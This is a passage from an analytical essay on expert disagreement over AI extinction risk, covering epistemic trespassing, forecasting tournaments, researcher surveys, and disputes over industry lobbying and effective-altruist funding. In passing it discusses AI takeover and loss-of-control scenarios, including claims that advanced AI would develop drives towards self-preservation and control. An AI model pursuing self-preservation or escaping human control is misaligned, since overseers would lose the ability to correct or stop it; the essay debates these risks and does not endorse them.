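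Another response is to bring in more kinds of expert. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) was a reply to the extinction statement, published the same day on the website of Jeremy Howard's organisation, fast.ai, with a note that planning for AI requires "cross-disciplinary expertise". The reply partly met that requirement, since Seth Lazar is a philosopher. The three argued that the greatest risks from technology had historically come from the people who controlled it, and that researchers should therefore study AI together with the social and political systems around it. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI to exist, which is not a question for engineers. However, their claim about history was also outside their main fields, and they made it with some confidence.

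### The same test applied to the sceptics

If Hinton leaves his field of competence when he says that AI may well end civilisation, so does LeCun when he says that it won't, because they are answering the same question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, lists published estimates from 0 per cent for LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Hinton, to almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two long-standing advocates of the extreme view. An estimate near zero requires as much knowledge of society as one near 50 per cent, and LeCun's may even require more. He expects machines to surpass people, so his confidence rests partly on a belief that companies and governments would give up an unsafe design, which is a prediction about economics and politics.

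Ng's case is mixed. Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question outside one's field, which he thinks is often proper, from holding a confident opinion about it. Ng was investigating when he wrote that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction and asked people who thought it could. But he also applied Amdahl's law, a rule about computers, to biology and terrorism when he used it to estimate how much AI would help someone make a bioweapon.

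Ballantyne calls using a familiar method where it doesn't belong "overzealous" transfer. Researchers once asked schoolchildren how old the captain was on a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters gave a number. One boy, who had answered 36, explained that adding was what you did in problems like this. Ng's calculation is far more sensible than that, but a microbiologist could judge better than he could whether it applies to a bioweapon.

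Cho stayed within his field of competence when he refused to give an estimate, but even he did not abstain completely. In the same interview he said that the stories in which AI kills everyone or cures everything were both "incorrect". That is a modest claim if he was rejecting certainty on either side, but if he meant that extinction would not happen, he was making the forecast he had declined to give. He also thought that talk of extinction was crowding out other subjects, which is a judgement about politics and the press.

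Both sides have some defences. Ballantyne considers three that a trespasser might offer and thinks that they seldom work:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that matter to the question, as is true of astrology.
- The trespasser's own evidence already settles the question.
- The trespasser's skills transfer to the new field.

A sceptic who thinks the study of AI existential risk is worthless might use the first defence, but would need to know that work well to dismiss it. The second is implausible for either side, because researchers probably would not still be arguing if somebody had conclusive evidence. The third requires a record of success in the new field. If a classical pianist claimed to play bebop, Ballantyne says, we would ask to hear it. Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists counts against him by that standard.

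Conditional claims are safer than unconditional warnings of extinction or promises that none is coming. Ballantyne allows experts to say what follows if another field establishes something. "If companies build goal-seeking machines far abler than people, nobody yet knows how to control them" is a claim within Bengio's field, and "if engineers follow my design, the machine will obey" is within LeCun's. Bengio said something like the first when he argued with LeCun in October 2023.

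The economics blogger Noah Smith raised a harder problem in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He read Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their lane, and asked who gets to decide where the lanes are. That reading is a little unfair, since Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions. But Smith's question still matters here, because the relevant field could be either AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from causing harm, or machine learning as a whole. Many people in AI safety presumably joined the field because they already believed in the danger, and many in machine learning have never studied it.

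Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more tolerant of trespassing than most philosophers. They think it is justified fairly often, provided that trespassers know how and to whom to defer. By deferring, they mean taking other people's opinions very seriously. That is good advice for Hinton and LeCun, who can follow a technical argument, but it is less useful to a newspaper reader, who must first decide whom to defer to.

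### How an outsider could choose

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. other experts' appraisals of their competence, including formal credentials;
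4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record of being right.

Credentials don't help much in this dispute, since Hinton and Bengio, who gave warnings, shared the Turing Award with LeCun, who rejected them. Arguments help a little, because a layperson who can't tell whether a technical premise is true, as is usually the case, can still sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman takes this as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns that a skilled debater can imitate it. This test would not have settled much in the Munk Debate, since each side had answers to some of the other's points.

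Goldman's treatment of agreement is mathematical. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a claim. A second expert, Y, who also believes it adds evidence only if

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

A guru's devoted followers fail this condition because they believe whatever the guru believes, whether or not it is true. A thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Experts who have read the same people and absorbed their assumptions may partly fail it too. Machine learning has a small elite, many of whom trained together, so long lists of names on either side are weaker evidence than they look. The members of this elite are not mere followers, however. Cho, for example, worked under Bengio and publicly disagreed with him.

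To illustrate how interests can affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 per cent of the research funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of the research funded by drug companies. Prominent people on both sides of the AI dispute have worked for companies with a stake in it, and Cho also worried about the money behind the warnings.

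Goldman thought that past records might be the best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may become one that anybody can answer later. For example, anyone in Santa Fe in 2130 will be able to check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse there that year. Forecasts of AI's abilities can eventually be checked in this way, and both sides have mixed records on them. But if AI did cause extinction, nobody could use the confirmation to judge who had been right. The nearest substitute is a record of predicting other events in politics, technology and economics, and some people have unusually good ones.

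### Specialists against trained forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which set "superforecasters" against experts on AI and other global dangers. The superforecasters had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions no more than a couple of years ahead. Over four stages, the 169 participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers paid for accuracy and persuasiveness. Because some forecasts reached as far as 2100 and could not be checked in time, the organisers rewarded people on the distant questions for correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast.

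The forecasts on AI, as Rose Hadshar reported them with the organisers, came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. These are the medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
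| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the danger from AI and least about the danger from nuclear war.

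The superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen once AGI existed. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a survey after the tournament in which the superforecasters gave only a 13 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. The organisers also asked people to suppose that it had arrived by then. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' before the supposition and six times after it.

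Judging by the reasons the teams wrote down, little of that question concerns neural networks. Those who doubted extinction said that millions of people live in remote places, that killing them would take a lot of resources and be pointless, and that governments would regulate AI or keep it away from critical systems. Those who feared it mentioned attacks on supply chains, the spread of AI into critical systems for its efficiency, and wars between AI systems in which people were collateral damage. An expert on logistics or government might know more about some of these subjects than Hinton or LeCun.

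The superforecasters were good at predicting society but had little experience of technical questions or distant dates, so it isn't clear that they were more competent than the experts. The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. They also quoted the full report's finding that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, and some of its funders have paid for much of the work on AI existential risk.

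By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Both groups underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of that happening by then, the experts 8.6 per cent. That is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' slow timetable for AGI. But people who did better on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about AI in 2100, so the kind of evidence Goldman hoped would be best favours neither side.

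Another result gave the sceptics some support. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, and the top fifth of the AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100. But that group was five people, and being good at predicting others' forecasts doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. In their article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested that people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. In comments on the announcement, a few participants attributed the lack of persuasion to slow written discussions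 and to work that took longer than they had expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the unworried group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

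Estimates this small are also sensitive to how the question is worded. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that.

The tournament is more informative about priorities. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. A person can therefore think Hinton's fears are greatly exaggerated and still want more work done on the problem.

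### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Machine-learning researchers know far more than most superforecasters about how AI works, but few of them study whether it might get out of control. Severin Field surveyed them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to find out how familiar they were with that subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

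In the survey, 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, while 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) As many as 58 per cent were equally unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and 33 per cent with the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI pursue human interests. Nobody was that unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, but that is a very basic topic in the field. Over 40 per cent were unfamiliar with each of two more specialised machine-learning ideas that Field asked about. Researchers often know little outside their own speciality, and AI safety is one speciality among many.

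People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

That may be true of some people, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. They knew the terms because of their work, and had probably chosen the work because they were worried. People who find the idea silly have little reason to read about it.

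Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages and then answered the questions about their beliefs again. One passage was Russell's explanation of the danger, and another was a news article that did not mention it. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage participants had read. A short passage teaches less than wider reading would, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's should have changed opinions more. Many participants also accepted the idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

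The most worried participants, in turn, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field's explanation also does not fit the best-known sceptics, such as LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who know the argument and reject it. LeCun argued about instrumental convergence with Russell at length in 2019, and Mitchell debated Russell in 2021.

Ballantyne advises researchers never to trespass on other fields alone, but to work with people who know those fields and will say when something sounds wrong. Hinton and Bengio have done this to some extent. Their 23 co-authors on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science that Field cites, included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. That makes the article harder to dismiss as engineers' sociology. But authors choose their collaborators, and Ballantyne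 acknowledges that a trespasser may not know whether a collaborator is typical of the other field.

### Coxon's warning and Marcus's reply

Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September 2026, having left Anthropic, he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. By 10 September the post had received more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026).

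Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

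Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticised both the AI companies and the people who predict extinction, answered Coxon's post two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against false online stories about his career, but distinguished what Coxon could know from what was outside his expertise. After three years inside the companies, Coxon could presumably say what people there commonly thought, but Marcus saw less reason to believe that such people understood how the wider world works. Even a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill would need a way to kill everybody, and Marcus had never seen anyone in that camp explain how with any sophistication. He added that people who imagined a war between humans and machines seemed to know nothing about war.

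The distinction is a good one, and it also applies among Coxon's own statements. When he described his colleagues' fears, he was a witness, and outsiders could check his account by asking other colleagues, which Hubinger's reply in effect allowed them to do. When he said that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, he might also have been reporting what he had seen, but Forlini complained that he gave no documents or specific incidents. When he told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, he was making the same kind of forecast as Hinton, with no better claim to know about politics or war.

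Hubinger's agreement is therefore strong evidence that the fear is common inside Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who work together may have picked up the fear from one another and so may not meet Goldman's condition.

Marcus was also forecasting, and he is not trained in war either, but his claim was narrower than LeCun's. He accepted that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, and in his headline he denied only that they would kill everyone by 2030. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who were much more worried than the superforecasters, had put the chance of that happening at 0.02 per cent. Hubinger's figure covers the years up to 2036, so he and Marcus could both be right.

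## The argument that the warnings served industry

Coxon and Hubinger both drew salaries from companies that build AI, and some sceptics thought that talk of extinction was good for those companies. One of them, Ng, told the Australian Financial Review in late October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (Business Insider, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears*, 2023). Open-source models here are those that anyone can download, modify and run.

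Accusations like this one tend to combine four claims:

1. AI companies invented the fear of extinction.
2. They exaggerate it to obtain rules that hurt their rivals and open-source models.
3. Sincere academics make that lobbying look respectable without meaning to.
4. Money from effective altruists determined which dangers people talked about.

Few of the sceptics made all four claims. Ng's phrase "creating fear" suggests that the fear was invented, but he was more careful in his letter in The Batch that same month, where he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. That December, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) said that large companies stood to gain from licences or heavy reporting duties, which would "pull up the ladder" and keep new competitors out. He added that non-profits could raise money to fight "phantoms" of their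 own making, and that individuals could earn speaking fees.

LeCun accused the companies of lobbying and the academics of helping them. Cho had complained in June 2023 about the money behind the warnings. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, Sutton told the Shanghai conference in September 2025 that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" were stoking the fear. He could have meant companies, charities or both, so his claim is too vague to test.

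The claim that the industry invented the fear is easy to reject, because the fear is older than the products. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2019 the idea was familiar enough for Zador and LeCun to publish an article against it. Altman may have found the fear useful for attracting staff and donors, but he would have been exploiting an idea that already existed.

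### The exchange of October 2023

The British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and Google DeepMind was advising it. On 29 October, replying to a question from Tegmark on X, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to favour the companies it should restrain. In the same post, which DailyAI reproduced, he said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He warned that if the campaign succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

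His reasoning depends on the control developers lose when they release a model as open source. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer who has published a model for download can't. A law that holds developers responsible for preventing misuse is therefore much harder for developers of open models to comply with, even if nobody intended that. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. Rules for approving medicines also favour large companies, which can afford the trials, but few people conclude that the rules exist only for that purpose.

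Hassabis denied the accusation two days later. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he listed three kinds of risk: harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by malicious people, and the long-term difficulty of controlling very capable machines. He wanted governments to start work on the control problem early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

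Hinton replied to Ng the same day. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a "big-tech conspiracy", and cited his own departure from Google as evidence against this: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported.

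Hinton's resignation from Google is good evidence that he was sincere, though not conclusive. He was 75 and working part-time, so he gave up less than someone in mid-career would have, and he still had an investment in Cohere. But he had no obvious way to profit from frightening people about his own field. His reply was less effective against what Ng and LeCun had actually said. Ng had accused companies rather than Hinton, and LeCun, by using the word "inadvertently", had granted that Hinton meant what he said.

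LeCun was less consistent about the executives. He wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implies that others were. Then he wrote that lying was "a big word that I haven't used". According to VentureBeat, he added that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but were wrong, exaggerated the danger, and had a superiority complex that led them to trust only themselves with AI. In another post, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, he said he knew that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

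That concession makes the accusation more plausible but less damaging. Executives can easily believe something that suits their business, and people are usually slow to question such beliefs. But LeCun's charge had changed from deception to a mistake that certain people could profit from, and he still had to show on other grounds that it was a mistake.

The argument about open models was partly about how dangerous AI is. When LeCun asked whether Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source, Hinton replied, "Let’s open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", as quoted in Benzinga's *Let's open source nuclear weapons too*. Elon Musk's position would have spared small developers. He said the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder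 Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). California tried to write a law on roughly that principle the following year.

### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

Most chief executives of the largest technology companies played down fears about AI, which is not what one would expect if fear of extinction served their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, telling an American television interviewer that humanity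 might at some point lose control of the technology.

The companies that did warn of extinction were mostly newer and more specialised, and their leaders had often held the view before they had much to sell. Ng and LeCun could reply that these were the companies they meant. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed and had reason to dislike free competitors. The best single piece of evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said a new government agency should license the most capable AI systems, the kind of rule that Ng called a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

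California's Senate Bill 1047 was a better test in 2024, because it would have imposed binding duties. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt a plan for preventing catastrophes and to publish honest information about it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a developer with a poor plan could have faced greater liability if somebody used its model to cause a disaster. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

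| Company or investor | Its leaders on extinction | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement | Sought amendments, then gave it qualified approval |
| Google | Hassabis signed; Pichai mentioned loss of control | Opposed it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg dismissed the fear | Opposed it |
| Microsoft | Nadella was not worried; its technology chief signed | Officially neutral, but preferred a national law |
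| xAI | Musk had warned of the danger for years | Supported it |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Y Combinator's head mocked the bill's effective-altruist supporters | Opposed it |

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the bill's focus on safety, but that the federal government should regulate dangers such as biological weapons because they were matters of national security. It also feared that companies and engineers would leave California. OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported. One would have given legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to computing resources for research, and the third concerned AI education. None of these would have made it harder for new companies to compete with OpenAI, and the one on research resources might have made it easier.

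OpenAI may have preferred federal rules because it expected to have more influence in Washington, or because it expected Congress to do nothing. But a company that used the fear of catastrophe to obtain regulation would presumably have welcomed a bill whose stated purpose was to prevent catastrophes. If OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted no binding rules, then the fear had become inconvenient. Altman did talk about extinction less as his company grew, and in late 2023 he said he did not think that we were "all going to go extinct".

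Anthropic's conduct can be interpreted in more than one way. Fortune (2024) described the company as heavily involved in removing burdensome obligations from the bill. The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, including dropping a planned regulatory division. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It said the bill would apply to large companies like itself "while largely exempting smaller players". It also said that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans similar to those the bill required, while some competitors had none.

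This last point gives the capture charge some support, because a law that forces rivals to do what a company already does will cost the rivals more than the company. But Anthropic asked for a weaker law, worried about officials overreaching, and declined to endorse the final bill outright. It also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill and whose other members, according to The Nation (2024), included OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta.

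Start-ups and large companies both opposed the bill. Local News Matters reported that more than 130 founders signed a letter with Y Combinator saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, joined a coalition that asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of start-ups, academics and independent laboratories. The coalition said these groups needed access to the latest models to compete. The bill exempted most of them, but their fear was reasonable because they would have lost access to open models if companies stopped releasing them to avoid liability. Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, although most of the companies that their warnings supposedly helped did not. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

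The companies disagreed more about regulation in 2025. That March, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government from the growing number of state AI laws. When Congress considered banning states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times. In September Anthropic endorsed a milder successor to SB 1047 that required large developers to publish their safety plans, and Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million in backing that opposed strict state rules. Anthropic behaved much as LeCun's theory predicts, but a sincerely worried company would have done the same. OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit his theory or Altman's earlier warnings very well.

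Huang thought Anthropic's motive was to keep AI for itself. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Huang was not neutral either, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and gains when there are more of them.

In July 2026 Hassabis made a proposal that bears on the charge of regulatory capture. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an American organisation through which brokerage firms pay for and help to run their own supervision. He had briefed the Trump administration and the heads of other leading laboratories for months before he went public, and he said the other heads broadly agreed. A body that the leading companies design together could easily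 favour them, even if they don't intend it to. It could also be the quickest way to get any oversight from a government that had until then left AI companies largely alone. To judge between these possibilities, it would help to know who pays for the body, who sits on it, and whether its rules apply to small developers and open models.

### Whether the academics gave the lobbyists cover

LeCun's accusation against Hinton and Bengio could be true even if neither had bad motives, because a lobbyist who wants a licensing law can cite a Turing laureate without permission. Altman and Amodei made this easier by signing the extinction statement alongside the most cited scientists in the field.

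But the academics asked for things the companies did not want. In October 2023 Hinton, Bengio and 22 others proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No company lobbied for this, and it would have required a large laboratory to divert a lot of money from its products. The following year most of the companies fought the bill that Hinton and Bengio supported. If the scientists' warnings helped the industry, the industry made little use of them when a binding law was proposed.

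LeCun's charge is also about the warnings' consequences, so it could be correct without being evidence against them. Suppose a doctor truthfully reports that a food additive is dangerous, and the manufacturer of a rival additive uses the report to drive a competitor out of business. The doctor has unintentionally helped the manufacturer, but the additive in the report is still dangerous. People who believed the doctor might write the regulation more carefully, but they would have no reason to doubt the report.

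### The money from effective altruists

VentureBeat added an editor's note to its June 2023 interview with Cho, saying that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, got more than 90 per cent of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation got most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple who are prominent donors in the effective altruism movement. Cho said he was "not a fan" of the movement and thought it was "driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk". He thought many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex" and wanted to rescue everyone from a doom that only they could see.

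This is the best documented of the charges. The money paid for an organisation with the staff to write a statement, contact hundreds of scientists and confirm their signatures. It has also paid for fellowships, research groups and conferences, and young researchers often study the danger they can get a grant for. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had attended effective-altruist meetings, so the worried specialists may not all be independent witnesses.

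The money explains much less about the famous signers. Hinton and Bengio had secure reputations, and neither depended on Open Philanthropy for a career. Bengio's non-profit LawZero accepted money from the foundation, but only in 2025, two years after he signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could raise far more from investors than any charity could offer them. Funders also choose people who already agree with them, so a correlation between money and belief does not show which came first. Medical charities likewise fund researchers who think their disease is important, and people don't treat that funding as evidence that the disease is made up.

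LeCun made the charge more aggressively in 2026, telling Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic" and a "complete disaster". He also pointed to family ties between Anthropic and its backers' circle. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun said that Dario Amodei "tries to distance himself" from the foundation but was "totally into it". Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though he and several of Anthropic's founders have attended the movement's events.

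These connections show that a fairly small group of friends and relatives has greatly influenced how people talk about AI risk. They give outsiders reason to discount agreement within the group. But the same connections could also have formed because people who shared a fear found one another, worked together and, in some cases, married.

### The sceptics' own interests

The same test applies to LeCun, who worked for Meta when he warned that regulation would destroy open-source AI. Meta was giving away Llama, its family of language models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that the company might want Llama to become something like Android, the free operating system that earns Google money through other services. Rules against open models would have damaged such a plan. When LeCun praised the one large company that he said was not lying, he was praising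 his employer, which had a business interest in his winning the argument.

The Decoder still thought that LeCun was speaking for himself, because a scientist of his standing could choose where to work and may even have persuaded Meta to adopt the strategy. LeCun later left Meta and went on saying the same things about extinction, which supports this view. Hinton similarly became more outspoken after leaving Google, and anyone who accepts his resignation as evidence of sincerity should give LeCun's some weight too.

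LeCun's new financial interest is harder to assess. Constantin (2026) noted in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that AMI Labs builds world models for industry. LeCun therefore gains if investors decide that LLMs are a dead end and that Anthropic's leaders have poor judgement. But he would also gain if investors thought LLMs were dangerous, since he could then offer his own design as the safe alternative. He made something like that argument in 2023. By 2026, when he had a company to promote, he was saying that LLMs posed no such danger, though it would have been more profitable to call a competitor's product dangerous.

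Ng's interests are easier to see. He runs AI Fund, which invests in start-ups, and he co-founded two companies that teach AI online. When he wrote in The Batch that fear of extinction was discouraging high-school students from entering the field, his evidence came from Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio. He disclosed the connection, and the students may well have said what he reported. But a firm that sells AI courses would notice students' reluctance sooner than most and be more concerned about it.

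His policy proposals also suit a start-up investor. He told the senators that governments should regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI models to electric motors, arguing that a two-horsepower motor and a hundred-horsepower motor can each run machinery in a weapons laboratory, so governments should regulate weapons and not horsepower. He wanted stricter transparency rules for companies with a hundred million users than for those with a hundred. Such rules would burden the largest platforms and spare nearly every company in his fund. They may still be good rules, although the comparison with motors fails if the most capable models can help with steps in weapons work that small ones cannot.

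Ng listed the incentives of large companies, non-profits and public speakers to exaggerate the danger, but omitted investors' incentives to play it down. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both opposed SB 1047, had many such incentives. Among the sceptics, Cho and Melanie Mitchell had less at stake in the regulation of large models, so their doubts are harder to attribute to money.

### Good marketing and the worst possible marketing

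Some critics in 2023 thought the warnings were advertising. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, wrote that belief in existential risk was a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies were using "to promote their products/shore up their position". The warnings could work as advertising because a company that says its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

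LeCun told Forlini the opposite in October 2026, saying that Altman and Amodei were terrifying the public and harming the whole industry, and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That spring he had sounded more like Whittaker. In an Axios interview quoted in Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, he advised people not to listen to chief executives, who gain from making their products sound powerful. He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment. Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that he also blamed those predictions for depression among high-school students.

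He could reconcile the two remarks by distinguishing between employers, who may want to buy an AI system if they hear it can do a lawyer's work, and voters, who may want to ban it if they hear it could kill their children. The same warning could also have attracted investors in 2023, when few people had thought about the subject, and become a liability by 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' computers. Neither Whittaker nor LeCun offered figures on sales, investment or recruitment, so both claims are guesses about how audiences react.

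The two guesses have opposite implications for how far to trust the executives. If the warnings sell products, an executive has a reason to make them whether or not they are true. If they are terrible for business, an executive who keeps making them is hurting their own company, and people seldom do that for a claim they do not believe. LeCun cannot consistently criticize Amodei for damaging the industry and also treat his warnings as a sales pitch.

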